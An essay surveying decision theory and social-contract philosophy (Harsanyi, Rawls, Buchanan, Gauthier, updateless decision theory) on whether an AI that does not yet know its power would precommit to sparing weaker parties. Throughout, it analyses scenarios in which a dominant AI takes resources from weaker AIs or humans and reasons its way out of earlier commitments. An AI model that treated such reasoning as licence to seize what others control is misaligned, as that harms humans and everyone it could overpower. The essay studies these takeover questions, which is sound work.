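# Precommitment to respecting others' boundaries by an AI that does not yet know its own power

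## The question, and the ideas it rests on

Precommitment to boundary respect is a proposed reason why a powerful artificial intelligence (AI) might leave weaker parties alone even though nobody could force it to. An agent that may turn out to be the weaker party has a reason to want the strong to spare the weak. An AI that does not yet know how strong it will be could therefore adopt a rule against taking what others hold, and keep to it after finding that it is the strong one. This proposal draws on two ideas. The first, from economics and political philosophy, is to choose rules for a society without knowing one's own place in it. The economist John Harsanyi used this device in 1953, and the philosopher John Rawls made it famous in 1971. The second comes from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and aims, and explains why an agent might follow a rule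 it would have chosen earlier. Since 2022, writers on AI have disputed whether such a rule would protect humans.

### Two AIs that have not met

Suppose two AIs arise in star systems a thousand light years apart. Each knows that the other system holds a civilisation at about the same stage as its own makers, but this information is a thousand years old. The other AI may already exist and have a lead that no latecomer could close. Each therefore puts its chance of being the stronger at one half. Without a rule, the stronger will take everything and the weaker will perish. Before they meet, both would prefer a rule that the stronger leaves the weaker its own star system. Once they meet and one learns that it is the stronger, following the rule can only leave that AI worse off.

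The case comes from *The Demiurge's Older Brother*, a short story on the blog Slate Star Codex. A newly built AI simulates the older AI it fears most, and the two settle terms inside the simulation, without any signal passing between the real AIs. Writers on AI call this acausal cooperation, because the parties cannot affect each other physically and rely on reasoning about each other's decisions. In one version of the bargain, both AIs adopt an average of their values, and in the other, the stronger AI leaves the weaker one to itself in its own system.

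Neither AI gains anything by being generous alone. If an AI turns out to be weak, the other AI's rule protects it, so its own rule is worth adopting only if the two AIs' choices are linked. In the story, the new AI therefore promises to compromise with AIs that have made the same promise.

It also begins by threatening to build weapons that would ruin whole regions of space, which makes the example less clear. Ordinary deterrence protects a weak party that can do such damage, so that party doesn't need anyone's ignorance. Luke Perrin, a reader of the story, worked through the possibilities in a comment. If each AI can easily wreck the other's systems, he expected something close to an even split. If the weaker AI can destroy only its own, the stronger can probably extort some of them. If the weaker AI cannot destroy anything quickly, it can only enjoy what it has until the stronger arrives.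 The argument from ignorance has to hold in this last case, where one side is a dominant party, meaning that it can take what the other holds while losing little itself.

### The terms

A boundary is the line around what a party controls (its body, territory, resources or internal workings), which others may cross only with its consent. Boundary respect is the policy of not taking or altering what lies inside another party's boundary without that consent, even when able to. Much of this vocabulary comes from the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in *«Boundaries», Part 1* (2022) described a boundary as something like a membrane, a layer that separates a living system from its surroundings. His examples were a cell membrane, a person's skin, a garden fence, a network firewall and a national border. He meant a feature of the world that an observer could find, not just a social convention. The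 requirement of consent comes from the norm of respecting boundaries. Critch and others argued separately, in 2022 and 2023, for why an AI's rule would protect boundaries rather than welfare or shares of wealth.

A policy fixes what an agent does in every situation it might meet. For the two AIs, a policy covers both what the AI does if it is stronger and what it does if it is weaker, and the AI chooses both at once. An agent that chooses single acts waits until it knows which case it is in. *Coherent care*, an essay on decision theory, attributes to Daniel Herrmann the view that the main theories are answers to different questions, because updateless decision theory ranks policies, while causal and evidential decision theory, the two standard accounts of rational choice, rank actions. If that is right, two AIs may agree about every fact even though one spares its neighbour and the other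 takes it over.

The prior is the set of probabilities an agent assigns before it makes some observation, here the observation of whether it is dominant. Judgements made before that observation are ex ante, and judgements made after it are ex post. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, draw the same line between preferences before and after uncertainty resolves. They also explain how economists distinguish risk, where all agents use the same probabilities, as at a roulette table, from uncertainty, where each agent has its own, as at a horse race. This distinction matters for two AIs that have never spoken. The even chance in the story is a case of risk. Real AIs would be closer to uncertainty, and one that thought it was likely to be dominant would see less merit in the rule than the other did.

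To compare a gamble with a sure thing, an agent needs a measure of how good each outcome is for it, its utility, and a way to combine the measures. The standard way is expected utility: multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add the products. For a gamble p that yields outcomes x₁ to xₖ with probabilities p₁ to pₖ,

U(p) = p₁U(x₁) + … + pₖU(xₖ).

The agent's choices depend on the shape of its utility function, but they stay the same if we add a constant to all the utilities or multiply them all by the same positive number. Much of the later dispute depends on that shape. Suppose each star system holds 100 units of resources. An AI in a world without the rule then has even odds of ending with 200 units or none, while an AI in a world with the rule keeps 100 for certain.

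- Linear utility, where each further unit is worth the same (U(x) = x): the gamble is worth ½ × 200 + ½ × 0 = 100, and the rule is worth 100.
- Concave utility, where each further unit is worth less than the last (here U(x) = √x): the gamble is worth ½ × √200 ≈ 7.1, and the rule is worth √100 = 10.

So both AIs prefer the rule if their utility is concave in resources. If it is linear, they are indifferent, and even a slight advantage makes a linear AI prefer the gamble. A reader of the story, aphyer, gives the example of an AI that wants only paperclips. If its utility is linear in paperclips, it would take a 50.001% chance of a universe full of them over the certainty of half a universe. A linear AI would still prefer the rule if conquest wasted enough. For example, if fighting destroyed 10 of the 200 units, the expected value of an even gamble would fall to 95, below the 100 that the rule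 guarantees.

No one has measured what shape an advanced AI's utility function would have. In the comments under Critch's essay, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo supposed that in the games that matter most, such as superintelligences dividing the cosmos, the stakes are too large for utility to be roughly linear. John Wentworth, another researcher, thought this seemed true. They were discussing a different bargaining theory, for which linear utility would have been convenient, whereas concave utility would be convenient for boundary respect. Neither offered evidence about any particular AI.

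Precommitment means binding yourself now to do something you may later have no reason to do. The standard example, which the story alludes to, is the philosopher Derek Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver who can read intentions finds a traveller stranded in the desert and will take him to town only if the traveller will pay on arrival. Once in town, the traveller is safe and gains nothing by paying. If he would refuse to pay for that reason, the driver leaves him in the desert.

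### Real, adopted and imagined ignorance

The arguments for respecting boundaries all rely on an agent that does not know its position, but "not knowing its position" does not mean the same thing in all of them.

An AI's ignorance of its own power can be real when it has just started running, has not met its rivals, and cannot tell how it compares with them. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock's *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) applies the same condition to human politics. In its chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a self-interested person chooses rules for collective decisions before the particular decisions come up. He would like to stay free to impose costs on other people, but he expects others to impose costs on him more often, so self-interest is enough to make him accept rules that restrain everyone, including himself. But real ignorance ends, and while it lasts,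 the odds are whatever the evidence supports, which may be far from even. An AI that puts its chance of overpowering humans at 99% has almost no real ignorance about humans, even if it knows nothing of what lives around distant stars.

An AI that knows it is dominant can also decide as if it did not know. The model case is a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging, which *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, works through with numbers. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it gives the agent $1,000, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $1,000 − ½ × $100 = $450, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of zero. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses the agent $100. An updateful agent, which chooses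 the best act given everything it has learned, therefore refuses, while an updateless agent pays because it follows the policy that looked best from its prior. In the two-AI case, the AI that finds itself dominant is in the position of the agent that has just seen heads.

An agent that adopts ignorance can still learn. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, made this point in a comment under the same essay, saying that an updateless agent takes in all the information it can and reacts as its earlier self would have wanted. But it is hard to say which earlier self. *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* notes that we describe the agent as having been told how the coin fell, then build a 50-50 prior for it anyway because the puzzle seems to call for one. A different prior can reverse the answer. If the agent's prior gave it an even chance of ending up in a world of lizards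 who richly reward anyone whose policy is updateful, it would refuse to pay on Earth, and no evidence that Earth has no lizards would change its decision. An AI's adopted ignorance would favour sparing the weak only if its prior gave enough weight to the possibility of being weak and to others who would return the favour.

Finally, ignorance can be imagined. Rawls asked which principles of justice people would agree to behind a veil of ignorance, not knowing their class, talents, race, sex or even their own values. In Mongin and Pivato's account, Harsanyi had an impartial observer judge a society as though he had an equal chance of being each of its members. Neither exercise requires anyone to be ignorant of anything, and the equal chances are assumed whatever the evidence. Both are meant to find out what is fair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* answers Ronald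 Dworkin's objection that hypothetical agreements bind nobody by explaining that Rawls never meant his to create new obligations, only to draw out what follows from moral convictions people already have. That reply works for Rawls, but it is of little use with an AI that has no such convictions.

Imagined, real and adopted ignorance are easy to confuse. Buchanan, looking back in *Rawls on Justice as Fairness*, recalled that he had first taken Rawls's approach to be "closely analogous, even if not identical" to the one behind his work with Tullock. A more recent essay, *The singularity is a veil of ignorance*, argues that the more change we expect from AI, the less we can say where we will end up, and the more our actual situation resembles Rawls's veil. Selfish people would then have a reason to want a society in which a randomly chosen member does tolerably well. Because this ignorance is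 real rather than imagined, people's odds of ending up in each position can differ. The essay concedes that rich people who expect to stay rich are less ignorant of their future position, though it expects enough upheaval to worry them too. Critch asks whether agents would have decided "behind a veil of ignorance" to respect each other's boundaries, and suggests that, if so, they might already have agreed to do so acausally. That agreement requires adopted ignorance, in which agents actually govern themselves by what they would have chosen behind the veil and don't just imagine the choice.

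The arguments of the following decades can be sorted by whether they need imagined, adopted or real ignorance. Harsanyi and Rawls need only imagined ignorance, because they ask what is just. The case for sparing the weak that grew out of updateless decision theory between 2009 and 2012 needs adopted ignorance, because it has to persuade an AI that knows it has won. Work since 2019 on commitment races, in which each party gains by binding itself before it learns what the other has done, is about AIs whose ignorance is real but will not last. The claim that humans are protected needs adopted ignorance if the AI first considers the matter when it is already stronger than they are. A 2023 argument relies on real ignorance that remains after victory on Earth, because an AI with no rival on its own planet may still not know whether something stronger exists elsewhere.

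### Two questions

Would an AI choose boundary respect from its prior? And would it keep to boundary respect once it knew that it was dominant?

The answer to the first question depends on how likely the AI thinks it is to be weak, how quickly additional resources lose value for it, how much conquest wastes, and how closely its choice correlates with the choices of others. An AI could have good reasons to say no. If it is nearly certain of winning, or values the last galaxy as much as the first, it may expect, before learning its power, to gain more by taking others' resources than by respecting their boundaries.

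A yes to the first question does not settle the second, because ex ante and ex post reasons differ in the case that matters. A reader called Loquat objected to the bargain in the story on this ground. Loquat argued that an AI weighing the bargain already exists, so worlds in which others might have prevented its existence are irrelevant to it, and only the costs and benefits of its future acts count. Loquat also asked how such an AI could be sure that its future self would make a sacrifice that benefits only its competitors.

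Philosophers of choice over time describe two standard kinds of agent in this position, and commenters on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* applied them to the coin toss. A sophisticated chooser foresees that it will not pay after heads, so it makes no plan that depends on its paying. A resolute chooser makes the plan and carries it out. Wei Dai, who writes on decision theory, observed that a sophisticated chooser would, if it could, rewrite itself before the toss into an agent that pays. Humans can rarely do this. An AI that could edit its own code might be able to, but it would have to do so before it learned the outcome. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies the general problem of when agents keep their properties over time, and sketches basic results for agents that maximise expected utility, including several updateless kinds.

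Sparing a neighbour also differs from paying a mugger once, because the AI learns only once that it is dominant but must hold back every day afterwards. *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes a similar case, in which the predictor returns every week and asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss. Had the coin landed the other way, the predictor would have paid the agent $10,000 a week. Judged by its prior, the agent should pay every week forever. The essay suggests that by the hundredth week the agent may well feel foolish for giving up so much for a world that never existed. It is inclined to think that an agent should at some point accept how the coin landed and stop paying. A dominant AI that came to the same view would stop sparing anyone.

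The policy could also lapse without the AI giving up on its prior. *Open-minded updatelessness* considers AIs that commit themselves early, under pressure from commitment races, before they have conceived of some relevant possibilities. It proposes that an agent that becomes aware of such a possibility should revise its prior and reassess the old commitment from the revised prior. Becoming aware of a possibility that its prior left out might therefore release such an AI from boundary respect, but learning that it is strong would not, since its prior already covered that case.

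## 1953 to 1975: choosing rules without knowing one's own position

### An equal chance of being anyone

In 1945, before Harsanyi, the economist William Vickrey asked which society a person would choose without knowing his place in it. The two independently arrived at a form of utilitarianism, the view that the best arrangement is the one with the most total utility, which for a fixed number of people is also the one with the highest average. Harsanyi made the argument in two pages without symbols in *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking* (1953), and later restated it several times.

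The argument starts from the difference between a moral judgement and a selfish one. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, gave the example of a man who prefers capitalism because he is a wealthy capitalist and would be at best a minor official under socialism. That is only a personal preference. The man would be making a moral judgement if he chose between the two systems without knowing his position in either. Harsanyi then turned this ignorance into numbers. In a society of n people, the man gives himself the same probability, 1/n, of taking the place of the best-off person, the second-best-off, and so on down to the worst-off. Finally, he chooses by expected utility. If uⱼ(x) is the utility of person j under arrangement x, then x is worth

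W(x) = (1/n)u₁(x) + … + (1/n)uₙ(x)

to him. This is the average utility of the society, so he always picks the arrangement where the average is highest.

Vickrey and Harsanyi differed over whose tastes the chooser should use to judge each position. Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, explains that Vickrey's chooser keeps his own tastes and is uncertain only about which income he will get. From 1955, Harsanyi's chooser also takes on the tastes of the person whose place he imagines occupying. Mongin thinks Vickrey's version has no ethical interest, because a person who judges everyone's situation by his own preferences is not impartial. But an AI that worries about turning out weak is like Vickrey's chooser, because it imagines itself as the weaker party with its present aims.

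### The theorem of 1955

Harsanyi's second argument, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, does without ignorance. It is usually called the aggregation theorem. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states it for a fixed population and a set of lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. There is one ranking of the lotteries for each individual, from better to worse for that individual, and one ranking from better to worse overall. The theorem has three conditions:

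1. The overall ranking obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. Each individual's ranking obeys them too.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall (the ex ante Pareto condition).

The third condition makes the overall value of a lottery depend only on how good the lottery is for each individual. The overall value and the individual values are all linear in the probabilities, so the overall value must be a weighted sum of the individual ones. The individuals' utility scales can therefore be chosen so that the overall value of every lottery equals the sum of their expected utilities.

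The theorem requires the weights to be positive but doesn't fix them, so a weak party's could be tiny. Harsanyi thought a rational judge would weight everyone equally, and the passage quoted in *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* shows that he based this on the equal chance of being put in anyone's place. The 1955 theorem therefore protects the weak no better than the 1953 argument does. It can even count against them. If two AIs with linear utility both prefer an even gamble on conquest to keeping what they have, the third condition makes the gamble better overall, although one of them will lose everything.

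### Rawls and the worst position

Rawls put a similar choice at the centre of *A Theory of Justice* (1971). In his original position, people who care only about their own and their descendants' interests must agree on principles for their society's institutions. Behind the veil of ignorance, unlike Harsanyi's chooser, they have no probabilities. They follow maximin, a rule that ranks each option by its worst possible result, so each of them judges a society as if he were sure to be its worst-off member. This leads to the difference principle, which prefers the arrangement that is best for the worst-off. In a stricter version, ties go to the arrangement that is better for the second-worst-off, then the third, and so on. Rawls gave basic liberties absolute priority over economic and social gains.

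Harsanyi accepted the original position but argued against maximin. In one of his examples, you live in New York and can take a dull, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago, but you can get to Chicago in time only by plane. The worst result of choosing the Chicago job is death in a crash, so under maximin you must refuse it, however unlikely a crash is and however much you want the job. By the same reasoning you could never cross a street. Harsanyi thought the difference principle gave equally bad answers about justice. In another example, a doctor has enough antibiotic for one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months of life. Under the difference principle, the cancer patient gets the drug because he is worse off.

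Rawls gave two answers in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974). First, he said that maximin was for large-scale questions about society, not for a doctor's choice between patients. Harsanyi replied that the example works just as well for a country deciding which patients its health system should favour. Second, Rawls separated maximin as a standard of fair distribution from maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty, and said that his reasons for the standard did not depend on the rule. This second point answers the New York example but not the antibiotic one, which is about distribution.

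Rawls and Harsanyi may have disagreed less than their examples suggest. According to Gustafsson and Mogensen (2025), in *Future generations and the evidential veil of ignorance*, Rawls thought of maximin as a rule of thumb for special conditions, one of which is that the chooser "cares very little, if anything" for gains above the minimum he can secure. Under those conditions, assigning equal chances and maximizing expected utility would very plausibly lead to the same choice as maximin. Such a chooser has extremely concave utility, which an AI might not have.

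### What the rules let the strong take

An example with three parties shows how these rules differ from boundary respect. A strong party, a weak party and a bystander each hold a star system that yields 100 units of resources. The strong party could get 130 units from the weak party's system by running it better. The table compares leaving the weak party's system alone, taking it without payment, and taking it but paying the weak party 110 units.

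| Outcome | Strong | Bystander | Weak | Average, linear utility | Average, square-root utility | Worst-off party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No taking | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| Taking | 230 | 100 | 0 | 110 | 8.4 | 0 |
| Taking with payment | 120 | 100 | 110 | 110 | 10.5 | 100 |

If utility is linear, the average rises from 100 to 110 when the strong party takes everything, so Harsanyi's rule ranks the taking above leaving the weak party alone. Concave utility, here the square root, reverses this ranking because the weak party's loss of its last 100 units outweighs the strong party's gain. But average utility still rises if the strong party can end with more than 400 units, which means getting more than 300 out of a system that yielded 100 to its owner. Rawls's difference principle forbids the uncompensated taking whatever the strong party gains, since it leaves someone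 with nothing.

Taking with payment passes both tests, at least with concave utility. It raises the average. The worst-off party, now the bystander, still has 100 units, and the second-worst-off has 110 instead of 100, which breaks the tie. But neither rule requires the weak party to agree to the exchange. Harsanyi's formula does count how much the weak party minds, and if it minds enough, the average falls. Even so, other gains can outweigh its refusal, whereas under boundary respect the refusal is decisive.

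Harsanyi's rule and the difference principle can also favour taking from the strong without their consent. If three parties start with 225, 100 and 25 units, moving 100 units from the strongest to the weakest raises the average square root of their holdings from 10 to about 10.8, so Harsanyi's rule favours the transfer. It also raises the smallest holding from 25 units to 100, so the difference principle favours it too. An agent that chose either rule behind the veil would therefore not have chosen boundary respect.

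Rawls's priority of liberty comes closest to a precommitment to respect others' boundaries, because it forbids trading a basic liberty for economic gain. His basic liberties include freedom of the person and the right to hold personal property, but not the right to own means of production. The priority would therefore protect a party's body, and probably an AI's internal workings if the AI counted as a person, but it might not protect a star system. Harsanyi rejected any absolute priority. He thought that a poor country might sometimes have to give up some civil liberty to start economic growth, and that a rigid rule would decide such cases wrongly.

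Yet Harsanyi drew something like a boundary when it suited his argument. Rawls had defended the difference principle with Immanuel Kant's principle that we should never treat people merely as means. Harsanyi answered that this naturally refers to using someone's person, that it has to be stretched to cover even the unauthorised use of his property, and that it doesn't cover denying him resources he never owned, like the antibiotic. But the formula for average utility gives this distinction no weight of its own, so taking a party's property and withholding unowned medicine count the same if they reduce its utility equally.

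### Why the chances should be equal

The table assumes that each position is equally likely. Suppose instead that an AI gives probability p to being the strong party and splits the rest evenly between the other two positions. With square-root utility, it prefers a world with taking only if p is above about 0.49, so it prefers a world without taking when p is one third, as in the table. When p is 0.8, the world with taking is worth 13.1 to it and the world without taking is worth 10.

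In his 1953 paper, Harsanyi moved in a single sentence from complete ignorance of one's position to an equal chance of being in any position. Mongin traces this move to Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which treats possibilities as equally likely when there is no reason to favour any of them. He shows that expected utility theory does not require this principle. In his version, each observer assigns his own probability to landing in each position, and these probabilities, which are usually unequal, become the weights in the formula. The weights are also unequal if the observer uses known frequencies instead. Mongin cites Rawls's remark that nothing known about the society justifies assuming an equal chance of being anybody.

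Harsanyi's general argument for using probabilities further weakens the case for assuming equal chances when the chooser is an AI. If someone must choose between a bet that pays $100 if a candidate wins an election and one that pays $100 if the candidate loses, his choice reveals whether he puts the candidate's chance above or below one half, even if he has never thought about the number. Similarly, an AI's decision whether to accept a rule against taking reveals roughly how likely it thinks it is to be strong. It may well have evidence about this, such as its computing power or how quickly it is improving, and by Harsanyi's standards of rationality it should use that evidence.

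A footnote to the 1975 paper gives a second defence of equal chances, that they may express the moral principle that everyone's interests deserve the same weight at the outset. Evidence about the AI's power cannot weaken this defence. But Mongin objects that it assumes the equal weights that the argument was supposed to establish. It also won't persuade an AI that doesn't already accept the principle. Harsanyi's chooser only imagines ignorance, by making "a serious effort to disregard" what he knows about his own position, and an AI that is really ignorant has no reason to make such an effort. Much later, work on updateless decision theory addressed whether an AI could disregard what it knows without a moral reason, by reasoning from its own prior.

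### What the utilities measure

Amartya Sen and John Weymark doubted that Harsanyi's sum had much to do with utilitarianism. It adds up von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which are numbers worked out from a person's choices between gambles. Sen and Weymark asked why these numbers should measure how well a person's life goes. If we replaced them with other numbers that rank the outcomes in the same order, the same social ranking would no longer be a simple sum. Rawls had objected that such utilities only reflect a taste for gambling, which has no moral importance. Harsanyi replied that a taste for gambling shows how much people want things. Someone who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000 must value $1,000 at least a thousand times as much as $5.

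Greaves defends Harsanyi in another way. She argues that before decision theory, words like "well-being" did not refer to one exact scale, so there was no original measure for Harsanyi to get wrong. On her view, the dispute is about meanings. She sets aside the problem of comparing one individual's scale with another's, which matters more here because the choice of scale can change what the rule recommends. Doubling the strong party's utilities would change none of its choices, but in the square-root example the total becomes 40 without taking and 40.3 with it, so the rule now favours taking.

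To put different people's utilities on a common scale, Harsanyi appealed to human psychology. He argued that the same basic laws govern everyone's preferences, so if I had your biology and life history, I would have your utility function, and I can estimate how well off I would be in your place. This argument is hard to extend to an AI and a human, or to two AIs of different design, because they may not share a psychology. Even among humans, Mongin doubts that the method produces agreement. A rich man with expensive tastes and a poor man with simple ones could understand each other perfectly and each prefer the other's life, so as observers they would apply different formulas.

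An AI that follows Vickrey instead of Harsanyi does not have to compare its utility scale with anyone else's, because it considers only how much it would value being in each position. But AIs with different attitudes to risk may then reach different answers. If each position in the table is equally likely, an AI with linear utility chooses the world with taking, and an AI with square-root utility chooses the world without it. Vickrey's argument gave everyone the same answer only because he assumed they all had the same attitude to risk.

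### Attitudes to risk

The philosopher Lara Buchak has proposed a rule between Harsanyi's and Rawls's. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, explains it by calculating expected utility in an unusual order. Start with the worst result, then add each possible improvement on it, multiplied by the probability of doing at least that well. For the taking in the table, with linear utility, this gives

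0 + ⅔ × 100 + ⅓ × 130 = 110,

which is the same as before. Buchak then lets the agent replace each probability p with r(p), where r expresses how it feels about risk. If r(p) = p², a cautious attitude that Buchak uses as an example, the taking is worth

0 + (⅔)² × 100 + (⅓)² × 130 ≈ 59,

well below the 100 that every party has without it. An AI could therefore prefer boundary respect to taking even if each further unit of resources were worth the same to it. An agent whose r turns every probability below 1 into zero follows maximin.

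Buchak applies this behind the veil of ignorance. The parties assume they are equally likely to be any individual. Buchak gives them the most cautious attitude to risk that is still reasonable, because one should not gamble with other people's prospects without knowing that they would accept the risk. The parties choose a rule that gives more weight to those who are worse off, but some weight to everyone.

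Weithman objects to the assumption of equal chances. If many people share a social position, the chance of landing in it depends on how many they are, so the parties need to know the size of each class under every principle they consider. He thinks they could not know this, because class sizes depend on wages, tastes and how people choose between work and leisure. Buchak had already answered this kind of objection in 2023. If we discovered laws of behaviour showing that a certain arrangement always puts 60% of people in the upper class and 20% in each of the others, Buchak argued, knowing this would not tempt anyone to favour themselves, so the veil need not hide it. Weithman replies that any such laws would depend on a society's technology, public services and culture. Principles chosen on the basis of these facts would take them for granted and could not be used to criticise them, and citizens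 who lived by such principles would not be fully autonomous.

The first half of this reply carries over to AIs better than the second. Before an AI has met any rivals, it does not know how many strong and weak parties there will be, and the numbers depend on which rule prevails, because weak parties disappear where the strong take everything. The worry about autonomy concerns what citizens owe each other, so it gives a self-interested AI no reason to ignore class sizes. Buchak's case for caution is also weaker for an AI choosing only for itself, because she requires caution of those who impose risks on others. Such an AI could have any attitude to risk, and even a cautious one may still prefer the world with taking. With r(p) = p² and linear utility, it does so once it puts its chance of being strong above about 55%.

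### Why enter the veil at all

Neither Harsanyi nor Rawls was trying to persuade someone without moral motives. Harsanyi held that each person has both personal and moral preferences, and he defined the moral ones as those the person would have given an equal chance of being anyone in society. This definition does not show that a person should act on the moral preferences when the two conflict. The people in Rawls's original position are self-interested, but they do not choose to go behind the veil of ignorance. Rawls put them there because he wanted principles that hold for everyone simply as moral persons. A dominant AI could therefore accept either argument, agree that taking from others is unjust, and do it anyway.

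Harsanyi wrote that if the original position had been a historical event, anyone but the worst-off could fairly complain about an ancestor who had agreed to give the worst-off too much priority. An AI that turned out to be strong could make the same complaint about its earlier self, though this doesn't settle whether it would keep the agreement.

Gustafsson and Mogensen give the parties a reason to accept restraint even if they care only about themselves. The parties belong to one generation, without knowing which, and must decide whether to save anything for later ones. Saving leaves them with less, and they cannot make earlier generations save for them. Gustafsson and Mogensen apply evidential decision theory, on which you should choose the option you would most like to learn you will choose. The parties assume that people in every generation comply with whatever principle they pick. Picking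 a principle of saving is then evidence that earlier generations saved, so even selfish parties have a reason to pick it.

The two AIs in the story could reason in the same way, since an AI that chooses to spare the weak might take its own choice as evidence that a stronger AI will spare it. But Gustafsson and Mogensen's parties are still behind a veil of ignorance, and they assume that everyone will comply. A real AI would need some reason to think that other AIs choose as it does. It would also care much less about what its choice suggests about stronger parties once it had good evidence that it was the strongest.

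## From 1975: whether the strong keep an agreement made before they knew they were strong

### The Foole and the strains of commitment

Suppose an AI agreed to spare weaker parties before it knew its own strength, and then learned that it was the strongest. It now has to decide whether to keep the agreement. Thomas Hobbes discussed the human version of this decision in *Leviathan* (1651). He thought that people without a government live in a state of war and escape it by making covenants, agreements in which one side trusts the other to do its part later. He introduced a character called the Foole, who says that there is no such thing as justice. The Foole accepts that people make covenants, but asks why anyone should keep one when breaking it would serve him better.

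Hobbes gave two answers. First, we should judge a breach by what the person could foresee, so one that turns out well may still have been a bad gamble. Second, nobody in a state of war can survive without allies. Someone who thinks it reasonable to deceive his allies can keep them only as long as they misjudge him, and he can't count on that.

Both answers assume that the person who breaks the covenant is vulnerable. Hobbes thought everyone was, because even the weakest person can kill the strongest by stealth or by joining with others. But a dominant party doesn't need allies and has little to fear from the party it robs, so the answers give it little reason to keep the covenant. Hobbes seems to have accepted this. In a later chapter, on God's right to rule, he wrote that if any man had had irresistible power, there would have been no reason for him not to rule everyone else as he saw fit.

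Rawls tried to deal with the problem before the agreement instead of after it. In *A Theory of Justice*, people behind the veil of ignorance agree in good faith, so they may not choose principles that they expect to be unable to keep once they learn their position. Rawls called this the strains of commitment. He used it chiefly against the principle of average utility, because someone who ended up with a poor life so that others could gain more might find the principle impossible to accept. Under boundary respect, the strain falls instead on the strong, who must pass up everything they could have taken from the weak.

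Rawls also argued that people would keep to just principles after the veil lifts because they develop a sense of justice. *The social contract in the lab* (Faillo, Ottone and Sacconi, 2015) points out that the parties behind the veil care only about their own interests and do not act from this motive. It appears afterwards, among people who know that their institutions could be justified from behind the veil and who expect one another to conform. Rawls thought that humans acquire it by growing up among people who care for them and treat them fairly. An AI might not acquire it, and the Foole's question would then remain unanswered.

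### Buchanan on shifts in power

In 1962, Buchanan relied on people's ignorance of their future interests, but in *The Limits of Liberty* (1975) he assumed they knew how strong they were. He started from anarchy, where each person divides his effort between producing goods, taking other people's and defending his own. In time they reach a point where nobody gains by dividing his effort differently, which Buchanan called the natural distribution. Everyone can then gain by agreeing to disarm, so they make a contract that settles who owns what. In his account, property rights begin with this contract.

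For example, suppose a strong and a weak party could produce 200 units between them. In anarchy, they waste 40 units on raids and guards and end up with 110 and 50. A contract that saves those 40 units could give them 130 and 70. The strong party then builds better weapons, so a new conflict would leave it with 170 units and the weak party with 10, while the old contract gives the strong party only 130. Buchanan expected a party in this position to break the contract or demand new terms, and the weaker party to concede if it understood what a conflict would now bring. The new terms would give the strong party between 170 and 190 units.

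Buchanan concluded from this reasoning that if one side is much stronger, the weak may agree to work for the strong in return for a little more than subsistence and an end to the raids. He called this a contract of slavery and thought that both sides could be better off under it than in anarchy. He also concluded that there may be no contract at all if the strong can eliminate the weak.

He also knew that people who make a contract are tempted to break it even when power has not shifted. His solution was for the parties, foreseeing this temptation, to set up a state that enforces everyone's rights. This works among humans because a state can be stronger than any one citizen. To hold a dominant AI to an early agreement, an enforcer would have to be stronger than the AI, and then the AI would not be dominant.

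Buchanan's people are updateful, meaning that they judge a contract by what they could get without it today. What they would have agreed to before they knew their strength doesn't matter to them. If powerful AIs reason the same way, an early promise to respect boundaries lasts only until the balance of power changes enough to make breaking it worthwhile.

### Gauthier's calculation

The philosopher David Gauthier thought there was a better answer to the Foole. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he asked which of two dispositions a self-interested agent should choose to have. A straightforward maximiser always does what is best for itself given what others do, so it breaks agreements when that benefits it. A constrained maximiser keeps agreements that benefit everyone involved, as long as it expects the other parties to do the same. With anyone else, it acts like a straightforward maximiser.

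Nobody would make agreements with a straightforward maximiser if everyone could read each other's dispositions perfectly, but straightforward maximisers would do better if dispositions were completely hidden, since they could cheat unnoticed. Gauthier thought real people are translucent, meaning that others can guess their disposition better than chance but not with certainty.

He then worked out how good the guesses must be. Let 1 be the value of cheating someone who cooperates, and 0 the value of being cheated. Mutual cooperation is worth c and no cooperation is worth n, with c greater than n. A fraction r of the population are constrained maximisers. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability p. When a constrained and a straightforward maximiser meet, the straightforward one cheats the other successfully with probability q. In all other cases, there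 is no cooperation. The expected values are then

constrained: n + r × p × (c − n) − (1 − r) × q × n

straightforward: n + r × q × (1 − n).

The constrained maximiser gains c − n whenever it recognises one of its own kind and loses n whenever someone cheats it. The straightforward maximiser gains 1 − n from each victim. It is therefore better to be a constrained maximiser if

p/q > (1 − n)/(c − n) + ((1 − r)/r) × n/(c − n).

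Gauthier's example sets c at two thirds and n at one third, which reduces the condition to p/q > (1 + r)/r, where r is the share of constrained maximisers in the population. If r is one half, they must be more than three times as likely to recognise each other as to be cheated by a straightforward maximiser. With p = 0.8 and q = 0.2, the constrained disposition is worth 0.43 and the straightforward one 0.40. If q rises to 0.4, the constrained disposition is worth 0.40 and the straightforward one 0.47. When only a tenth of the population are constrained, the ratio must be above 11, so the first few constrained maximisers would find it hard to do well.

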